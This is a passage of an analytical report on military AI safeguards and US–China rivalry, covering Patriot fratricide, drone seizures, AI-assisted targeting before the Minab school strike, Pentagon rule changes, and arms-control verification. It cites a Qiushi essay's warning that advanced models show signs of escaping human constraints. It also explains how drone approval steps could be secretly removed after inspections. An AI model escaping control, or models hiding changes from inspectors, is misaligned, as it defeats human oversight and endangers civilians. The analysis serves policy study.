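After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before anything could fire. On 2 April a battery's radar showed what appeared to be a ballistic missile. Its commander ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The target was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, and its pilot died. The precaution failed because the people using it did not realise that readying the launchers would cause the system to fire.

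The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. The batteries also shot down two coalition aircraft by mistake, so 18 percent of the 11 targets they engaged were friendly. That was only about one mistaken shootdown per 20,000 coalition flights, but almost everything in the sky belonged to the coalition, so even a very low error rate was dangerous.

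Great-power competition contributed to these deaths only indirectly. Patriot's designers built in so much automation partly because they expected mass Soviet air attacks, and the board noted that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. The crews in Iraq used the same procedures even though they faced very few missiles. Poor training, missing equipment and fear of a missile strike are enough to explain the rest of what went wrong.

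The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to check the source of the claim, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and no independent source to check. A war over Taiwan would involve many decisions made that quickly and without independent confirmation, as missiles and drones arrived together with friendly aircraft among them.

### Lost drones and a stolen glider

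In December 2016 the crew of the *Bowditch*, an unarmed US Navy survey ship, were recovering two underwater gliders off the Philippines. Gliders are slow drones that measure water properties such as temperature and saltiness, which affect how sonar works. A Chinese navy vessel that had been following the *Bowditch* lowered a small boat and took one of them. The Americans demanded it back by radio, without success. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unknown object to protect passing ships. China returned the glider five days after taking it.

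Chinese sailors took the glider deliberately, so this was not a machine error. The rivalry between the two countries was the direct cause, because the United States was studying waters that matter to both navies' submarines. The seizure is evidence of how governments treat uncrewed equipment. The glider cost about $150,000, had no crew and held no secrets, according to the Pentagon, so the United States could settle for a protest.

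In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans on board for 11 days. That dispute was far more serious than the glider incident, but it also ended without fighting, so the lack of a crew can't be the only reason the glider incident ended peacefully.

Other drone encounters have also ended without escalation. In September 2022 Taiwanese soldiers shot down a small civilian drone over an islet they hold near the Chinese city of Xiamen, and China did not retaliate. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. The American defence secretary phoned Russia's defence minister the next day. These cases fit the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found in war games and that Trump showed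 after Iran shot down a drone in 2019.

However, governments do not always treat drones as expendable. In 2013, after reports that Japan might shoot down foreign drones that entered its airspace, China's defence ministry warned that this could amount to an act of war. In each of the real incidents, people also had hours or days to choose a response, which they would not have had if a drone had returned fire automatically.

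### Target lists in the Iran war

Much more is known about targeting in the war with Iran than about the Chinese ship, partly because one of the errors killed many children. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. They used the Maven Smart System, which had Anthropic's Claude built into it and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Nobody has shown that the suggested targets were the same ones American forces hit.

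On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Investigators describe errors made before launch, when people and decision-support software put together the list of targets. Tomahawks fly to a location that planners choose in advance, so this was not a case of an autonomous weapon choosing its target. The attack drone LUCAS, which first saw combat in this war, was not involved.

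The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed that walls now separated it from the base and that it had its own entrances and a playground. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, still listed the site as military.

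Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described a series of smaller failures to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left little time to finalise targets, and units that protect civilians had lost staff and never reviewed the site. Planners also relied too much on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* explains that some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

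The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the available reporting does not show AI independently choosing the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions about what to hit. Planners working on paper from the same database could have made the same mistake. In a very similar case in 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had misidentified the building and the databases meant to prevent such errors did not show that the embassy had moved. An intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not stop the attack.

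AI mattered in Minab mainly because it helps planners produce longer target lists faster, so the number of mistakes can grow even if the error rate stays the same. If planners are right about 99.9 percent of their targets, a list of 1,000 will still contain one mistake on average. More checking would have been feasible. A fresh one-hour review of each of 1,000 targets would have taken 125 people one eight-hour shift. An optional planning process called target vetting tests the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

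Software could also have caught the error. Some targeting experts want targets automatically checked against public services such as Google Maps, with anything odd sent to a person. After the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind each target. The Pentagon had mostly wanted AI for speed, but both of these measures would use it to slow down doubtful attacks.

China had little to do with this. The hurry came from a decision to hit Iran hard on the first day. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession during two decades of counter-terrorism. If so, the Pentagon had too few specialists partly because it had gone years without preparing for a large war, and earlier attention to China might have made the mistake less likely.

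### Why nobody can count close calls

Comparable errors had happened before, according to CNN's sources and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, but nothing else about them is public. Intelligence reports are secret, and people who quietly correct a colleague's error have little reason to tell a journalist. The error about the ship became news because aircraft had taken off and four people talked about it months later.

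Errors that kill civilians are harder to hide, but governments can still withhold the explanation. In July 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to Minab. By September the main investigation had been almost complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released it.

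Some mistakes leave no trace. If a chatbot wrongly cleared a ship full of missile parts, the ship would sail on without setting off any alarm. The known cases therefore over-represent false alarms that someone caught and mistaken attacks that outsiders could see.

A count of public incidents can even rank two armed forces in the wrong order. In the invented example below, each makes 1,000 serious errors with AI. The first catches far more of its errors, but the second is ten times better at keeping secrets.

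| | Careful but open | Careless but secretive |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in time | 900 | 500 |
| Errors acted on | 100 | 500 |
| Caught errors that become public | 9 (1%) | 0 or 1 (0.1%) |
| Errors acted on that become public | 10 (10%) | 5 (1%) |
| Total the public hears about | 19 | 5 or 6 |

Nearly all the detailed cases are American, which limits any comparison with China. The story of Minab came out through congressional questions, leaks and unfriendly reporters, and the PLA faces no equivalent. In 2024 American officials, not Beijing, revealed that a new Chinese submarine had sunk beside a pier near Wuhan. The PLA could conceal a misread sonar contact or a false report from a DeepSeek tool much more easily than a sunken submarine.

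Chinese commentators have discussed the American error freely. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Feng (2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who warned of the danger of putting speed before verification and called for joint ways to manage such crises. The article does not mention any mistakes the PLA may have made with similar software.

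Even for the United States, the known errors are not enough to calculate an error rate. Staff entered tens of millions of prompts into GenAI.mil in five months, most of them probably about routine office work. Nobody has published how many contributed to intelligence reports or how many of those produced wrong answers. A fair test would also need the error rate of analysts working without AI, who were responsible for the mistaken *Yinhe* accusation and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

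## Safeguards under competitive pressure

Too few mistakes become public to show whether either country's armed forces are growing less careful. Outsiders can more easily track the rules for autonomous weapons and the number of people who test weapons or protect civilians, at least in the United States. If rivalry with China is weakening these safeguards, one would expect the Pentagon to be loosening them most for the weapons it would use against China, and its decisions to be hard to explain in any other way.

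### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. The January 2023 revision, the latest public version, added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to help with reviews, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. The armed forces must test each weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get instructions from its operator. Lawyers must check that it complies with the law of war, and operators need proper training and controls they can understand.

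Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

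The table applies these rules to five cases.

| Case | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A LUCAS drone that flies to the programmed position of a radar | No | A person chose the target |
| A drone that attacks any landing ship it finds in the Taiwan Strait | Yes, twice | A class of ships is not a specific target group |
| A warship's automatic defence against incoming missiles | No | The crew supervises it, and it defends a crewed ship |
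| A supervised gun that protects a drone boat from other drones | No | The directive also exempts the defence of uncrewed vessels |
| Software that proposes a list of targets | No | The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons |

The directive therefore did not apply to the chatbot that misjudged the Chinese ship's cargo, and it probably did not apply to the software that suggested targets in Iran. The warship's defences and the supervised gun are exempt from the senior review but still need testing.

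The exemption from senior review for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends to use them. A drone that could carry out an attack on its own is exempt if it has no mode meant for doing so. The chair of the UN expert group took a stricter view in September 2026, focusing on what a system can do.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not cover testing or the legal check, which other parts of the directive require. Under the directive, the armed forces are to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", rather than the lowest possible level, while still achieving the mission. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable".

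Some complaints about the review process have a military basis unrelated to China. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Ukraine's long-range drones change every four to six weeks. If an American drone changed that often, and each change were substantial, it would need nine to thirteen new reviews a year.

Nobody outside the government knows how strict the reviews are in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through one (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the Pentagon had waived it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that officials have since said little about how they apply the directive. Just Security found no reports that the United States authorises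 fully autonomous weapons for offensive use, but it also found no direct official denial.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. By law, it must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service.

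To justify speeding up military AI, Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), cites "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and alleges that unnamed competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight. It also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct, so it does not by itself lower the standard for weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter about the rewrite, Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing incidents that would end U.S. access to foreign bases.

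### Fewer testers and civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon can weaken the directive without changing its text by cutting the staff who carry it out. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, this office sets testing standards for autonomous weapons and approves the test plans for major programmes.

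In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The fiscal 2027 budget request then proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The armed forces still run their own tests, but they also want their programmes to succeed, and the office exists to check their work.

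In March 2025 news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close its office for reducing civilian harm and a related training and research centre. Both came out of a 2022 Biden administration plan. The centre was hard to abolish because Congress had written it into law, but the work of reducing civilian harm lost many of its staff. The understaffed units included those that failed to review the school site in Minab before the 2026 strike.

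These cuts were part of a much larger reduction in which the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total. Hegseth said this would make the government more efficient. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no plan to review the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

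A second GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, looked at ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of them said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles are nonbinding guidance from a 2021 memo.

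The division that promotes these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials said they had been busy with other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. The gap in meetings began before Trump returned to office, so his administration's dislike of regulation and the 2026 strategy cannot explain how it started.

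### What the January 2026 strategy says about risk

Hegseth's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued as a memo on 9 January, is the clearest official statement that speed should come before caution. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how well a system does what people intend, but which officials also use to mean agreement between departments. He made the same point in a speech that month just after complaining about slow committees, which fits the second meaning. On either reading, he was telling staff to treat delay as the greater danger.

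In his memo, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements that do not come from law. Most of Directive 3000.09 is policy, not law, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it, though no public record shows that it has done so. The memo requires regular measurements of how quickly staff deploy AI and how much they use it, but no count of errors or accidents.

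Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race" and of adversaries but did not name China. He also wrote that the United States was already ahead in adopting military AI. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can use its lead to take more precautions, so Hegseth's argument for accepting more risk is stronger if the US lead is small or shrinking. His memo contains no evidence on whether it is.

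Approval can sometimes be faster without being less careful. In a memo on defences against drones signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth asked commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Under the memo, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a change creates a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should also take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. A duplicate review may add little safety, and a base without working defences is in danger every day it waits. The 10-day limit could do more harm if a new weapon raises difficult legal questions.

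Some new Pentagon policies add safeguards. Since September 2026, a person has had to approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The targeting doctrine that anticipates fully autonomous systems also contains new material on reducing civilian harm and warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone, NDTV reports. These policies still have to be applied, and the department now has fewer people to do that.

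### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also directed officials to include "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon was already using, refused to drop its bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that today's models were too unreliable to control such weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented.

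In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

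Officials did mention China. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CBS News during the dispute that the department had to prepare for what China was doing. But the argument that won in the appeals court was about the supplier's power over its product. Trump's June order applies the same concern to all vendors, none of which should be able to disable or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on. A government would want that guarantee whether it was preparing for war with China or fighting Iran.

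Punishing one of the country's strongest AI companies is also hard to explain as part of a simple race against China, because it makes a leading model harder for the armed forces to use. A dispute over who decides how the armed forces use AI explains it better. Supporters of the Pentagon can reasonably say that elected officials should decide this, and Directive 3000.09 applies whatever a contract allows. But a supplier may know more than its customer about how a model fails. If the Pentagon overrides a supplier's warnings about such failures while cutting its own testing staff, it loses two sources of caution.

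### Pressure from Congress

Congress has been adding oversight through the defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09, and the following year's act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. The act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that explains the reason. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026) that no rule requires a further notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

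The 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but gives it until January 2028. A system counts as major if it is in operational use and at least 500 people in the department use it each year. An experimental swarm controlled by a small elite unit might never meet that threshold, even though its mistakes could do far more harm than those of a widely used office chatbot.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, proposed two bills in 2026. He wrote one, on military AI and autonomous weapons, with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The other, with Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether relying on AI erodes essential military skills. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included the Cotton bill and substantial parts of the Subramanyam bill in its draft of the 2027 act. The rest of the draft drew mostly on a proposal by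 Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

The Senate draft would turn the directive's review process into law. It would require autonomous weapons to have a way for people to stop them and a record of how they chose their targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses, which would allow a count of the close calls that now stay secret. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its Republican and Democratic supporters evidently think controls and rapid adoption are compatible.

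The draft does not directly address the waiver, and it relies on the testing office whose budget the administration wants to cut. It would also give a new command for autonomous systems its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The organisation in charge of the weapons would help decide whether they work. The House version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and leaves more details to the department.

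Rivalry with China can also lead to more caution. The 2026 act bans the Pentagon from using DeepSeek and requires standards to protect military AI from data poisoning and tampering, which a rival might attempt. In his letter, Gallego cited the threat of foreign manipulation as a reason to slow down.

### Chinese rules and the Qiushi essay

China has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that specifies which officials must approve a weapon or when they can skip a review. Its public commitments, such as the defence ministry's March 2026 promise of human control, are much more general.

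A paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022 was more precise, but it described a very narrow category of unacceptable weapons. Such a weapon would be lethal, operate without human control for its entire mission, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a drone that hunts only for warships would be acceptable, and so would one with an off switch.

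Bresnick's review found that PLA authors have been franker about unreliable AI and weak testing standards. Xi's July 2026 call for rigorous testing could mean either that the PLA takes testing seriously or that he thinks it does too little of it. Many PLA requests to companies set short deadlines that leave little time for testing, although most of those requests were for small projects.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced AI models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject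 to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay suggests that Chinese leaders do not simply ignore the danger of losing control of AI, but it concerns general models and international governance, and it does not bind the PLA. The American debate shows that a government can worry about superintelligence while fielding drones with too little testing.

Almost nothing is public about how the PLA tests and approves weapons. No Chinese equivalent of the GAO publishes audits of military AI, and no independent legislature requires notice of waivers. The American record on safeguards, like its record of known errors, looks worse partly because it is more open. Trump's claim that competitors have little regard for human oversight may be true of the PLA, but the public evidence cannot confirm it. If Washington loosens its rules because it assumes the worst about Beijing, and Beijing does the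 same, both could become less careful without good evidence about the other.

### How much of this rivalry explains

The main American changes have several plausible causes.

| When | Change | Reason officials gave | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to August 2025 | The responsible AI council stops meeting | Other work | Overstretched staff |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon moves to close civilian-harm offices | A general focus on "lethality" | Dislike of regulation |
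| May 2025 | Hegseth halves the testing office | Savings and faster delivery | Dislike of regulation, perhaps with some racing |
| January 2026 | The AI strategy puts speed first | A race with adversaries | Racing and dislike of regulation |
| June 2026 | Trump orders a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 | Past bureaucracy and competitors' conduct | Racing and dislike of regulation |
| September 2026 | Hegseth shortens counter-drone approvals | Drone threats | Wartime demand |

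Competition with China is unlikely to be the main cause of the 2025 cuts. The Biden administration faced the same rival and started Replicator to counter it, but also set up the civilian-harm programme and kept the senior review when it revised the directive. China's capabilities changed little between the end of 2024 and March 2025, but a new US administration took office in that period. Hegseth had criticised restrictive rules of engagement for years, drawing on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which were not fought against China.

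Racing is a better explanation for the changes of 2026, because both the January strategy and Trump's June order cite competition to justify speed. But it may only have made an existing policy easier to defend. Officials who already want fewer rules have a reason to cite a foreign rival, as do officials who want money for drones.

The new waiver notices could provide better evidence, since the Pentagon must explain in each one why a weapon skipped the senior review. It will again be giving its own reasons, but they will concern particular weapons, so Congress can check them. A waiver for a drone already in combat use in the Middle East would suggest wartime demand. A waiver for an anti-ship drone that no unit will receive for three years would be hard to justify as urgent, unless officials expected a war with China soon.

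Comparing cuts in testing time across weapons would reveal more about the effect of rivalry than reading the explanations for those cuts. For example, if testing time had fallen by 30 percent for weapons of little use against China and by 50 percent for weapons designed for the Pacific, rivalry could account for the additional 20 percentage points, while the first 30 would need a more general explanation. The weapons compared would have to be of similar age and complexity, because new types usually need more testing. The Pentagon holds the data on testing time, and the GAO could request it.

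If the shorter counter-drone approvals lapse once the threat to American bases recedes, wartime demand probably caused them. If a future administration restores the testing office while competition with China continues, that competition was not enough to keep the office small.

For China, researchers would need to know how long the PLA tests its weapons, who can reject one, and whether those practices changed after American announcements such as Replicator. Procurement notices might reveal part of this, because the PLA would have to buy test ranges, target drones and evaluation software if it were testing more. A lack of such notices would prove little, since the PLA could test in secret or through its own institutes.

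## Agreements between Washington and Beijing

If each government assumes the worst about the other's safeguards, common rules could in principle reassure both. The United States and China have discussed military AI since 2024 and reached several short understandings, but none includes a way to verify compliance.

### From Geneva to the 2026 summits

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement.

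On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this wording from the White House record. The pledge is clear because it covers only one decision. A year later, Breaking Defense (2025) was still urging the two governments to work out how to implement and verify it.

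Official contact on AI then lapsed. China raised the subject in general terms when Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, but no further talks had followed by May 2026, according to CNAS (2026). In February 2026, both countries declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

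Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists results of Xi's state visit to Washington in September. They include the AI dialogue, with its next session in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The document also says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

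The AI channel and the military memorandum deal with different dangers. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, negotiated the channel with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who oversees economic policy. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents" and hackers outside government, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. A collision between two drone boats would be a matter for the armed forces, whose memorandum was still unfinished.

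Trump also set limits on cooperation. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to its rival.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he called "super intelligence" or SI, the administration's preferred name. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries Xinhua's account. The American delegation at a UN weapons conference that week gave a third version, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary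 of The Guardian's reporting.

| Who | Wording | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision made by AI, however small |
| Bessent, in the same sentence | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only |
| Bessent, later in the interview | "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the start of a major operation |
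| The US delegation in Geneva | The leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons | A discussion, with no claim of agreement |
| Xi, according to Xinhua | The two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | AI in general, with no mention of military operations |

Xi's sentence is a proposal for what the two countries should do, and it closely resembles earlier statements by Chinese officials. Trump was vaguer than Bessent. He told reporters that the two sides had agreed on "joint guardrails", and the White House did not answer a request for more detail before publication (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent may have accurately described a private agreement, but China has not publicly committed itself to his wording.

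Even on Bessent's account, nobody has defined a "major" operation. An invasion of Taiwan would presumably count, but a single drone boat firing on a Chinese patrol vessel probably would not. Yet a small clash like that is a likely way for an unintended war to begin, so a pledge limited to major operations leaves out many of the cases where a machine's mistake would be most dangerous.

"Involved" could mean that a person approves each target, supervises the weapons or only orders the operation. A commander could approve a week-long campaign and then let drones choose every target. People were also involved when American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship and when they struck the school in Minab, so both operations would have satisfied Bessent's formula.

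It is also unclear which machines the understanding covers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons do not use AI. Israel's Harpy targeted radars long before modern AI, so a pledge about AI might not apply to it.

American and Chinese experts have tried to settle such questions unofficially. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University found that their experts needed parallel glossaries to understand each other's terms, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). By October 2025 they had not agreed on a common version. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", but the American terms did not include it.

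### The UN conference in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The convention has 128 parties, and each of them can block a decision. They last banned a new type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons and wanted a treaty within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for the same timetable. The United States suggested five years. France tried to combine binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

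The talks ended early on Saturday, 21 November. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave their expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The new mandate is a step forward from the previous review conference, in 2021, which only told the experts to keep talking. However, the work could still end in a non-binding document or no document at all.

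Russia did most to obstruct the conference. Its objection on the first day to observers, including the European Union, pushed the discussions into informal sessions. It later demanded changes to unrelated parts of the draft report. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept, although they opposed a binding treaty.

RBC-Ukraine also reported in September that American and Russian delegates had removed an earlier draft's requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The reported removal is hard to reconcile with Bessent's account of Shenzhen, unless a person can be "involved" without checking the target.

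China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one. More than 100 countries wanted new international law, and in October, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had backed negotiations. Those states could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. But the United States, China and Russia have joined neither of those bans, and a new treaty without them would not limit what Washington and Beijing build for a war over Taiwan.

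### Why China can support a ban

China would give up very little under a ban that followed its own definition, although its position in Geneva looks more restrictive than the American one. In the paper it submitted in 2022, China condemned only weapons that combine five extreme features, including killing indiscriminately and learning in unexpected ways. Even the Harpy would not meet that definition, because it attacks only radars and does not learn.

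China had taken a similar position in 2018, when it called for a short protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Since then the PLA has continued to work on swarms and autonomous undersea vehicles, and China's public proposals would not have required it to stop.

Supporting a protocol also carries little risk for China as long as Russia or the United States is likely to block one. Beijing can side with most countries without finding out what a treaty would require. Its support may still be sincere. China welcomed the working description that the experts adopted in September, even though that description is much broader than China's own definition.

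The next two years should give better evidence of whether China is willing to limit itself. The conference's Swiss president said the work would separate weapons that countries can prohibit from those they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. If China insists that only weapons with all five features belong in the first group, the prohibition will cover almost no weapons that anyone wants to build. If China accepts a ban on a weapon the PLA is buying, that would be strong evidence of its willingness.

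### Why inspectors could not settle the matter

Nuclear treaties relied on things that inspectors could count. Under New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could visit the other's bases up to 18 times a year and check the number of warheads on a missile. Between visits, they could watch silos and submarines by satellite.

Software alone may determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval. An inspector could examine the code and record a digital fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single line. But the owner could install a different version as soon as the inspector left, perhaps by radio and on thousands of drones at once.

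Random checks would detect only changes made before the visit, so a country could avoid detection by waiting until the inspectors had left. If a country had 10,000 drones and secretly removed the approval step from 1 percent of them before a visit, inspectors who examined 100 drones would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Each side would also have to let its main rival study its weapons. Code that shows how a drone recognises a destroyer would help the destroyer's navy design a decoy. Kritski and Almeida (2026) add in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that AI's capabilities change quickly and are hard to measure, so a technical limit could soon be out of date.

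A weapon's hardware can give a few clues about whether a person will approve its attacks. A drone with no receiver cannot receive approval in flight, but a receiver does not prove that anyone will use it. Records of how a weapon chose its target could help investigators after an accident. A government could show these records to the other side, but it could also forge them or refuse to share them because they revealed too much.

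Governments could instead limit the number or range of drones, which are easier to observe than their software. But small drones fit in shipping containers, and factories can make thousands a month. Limits on large submersibles or drone wingmen would be more practical, but neither government has proposed any.

### Hotlines, encounters and tests

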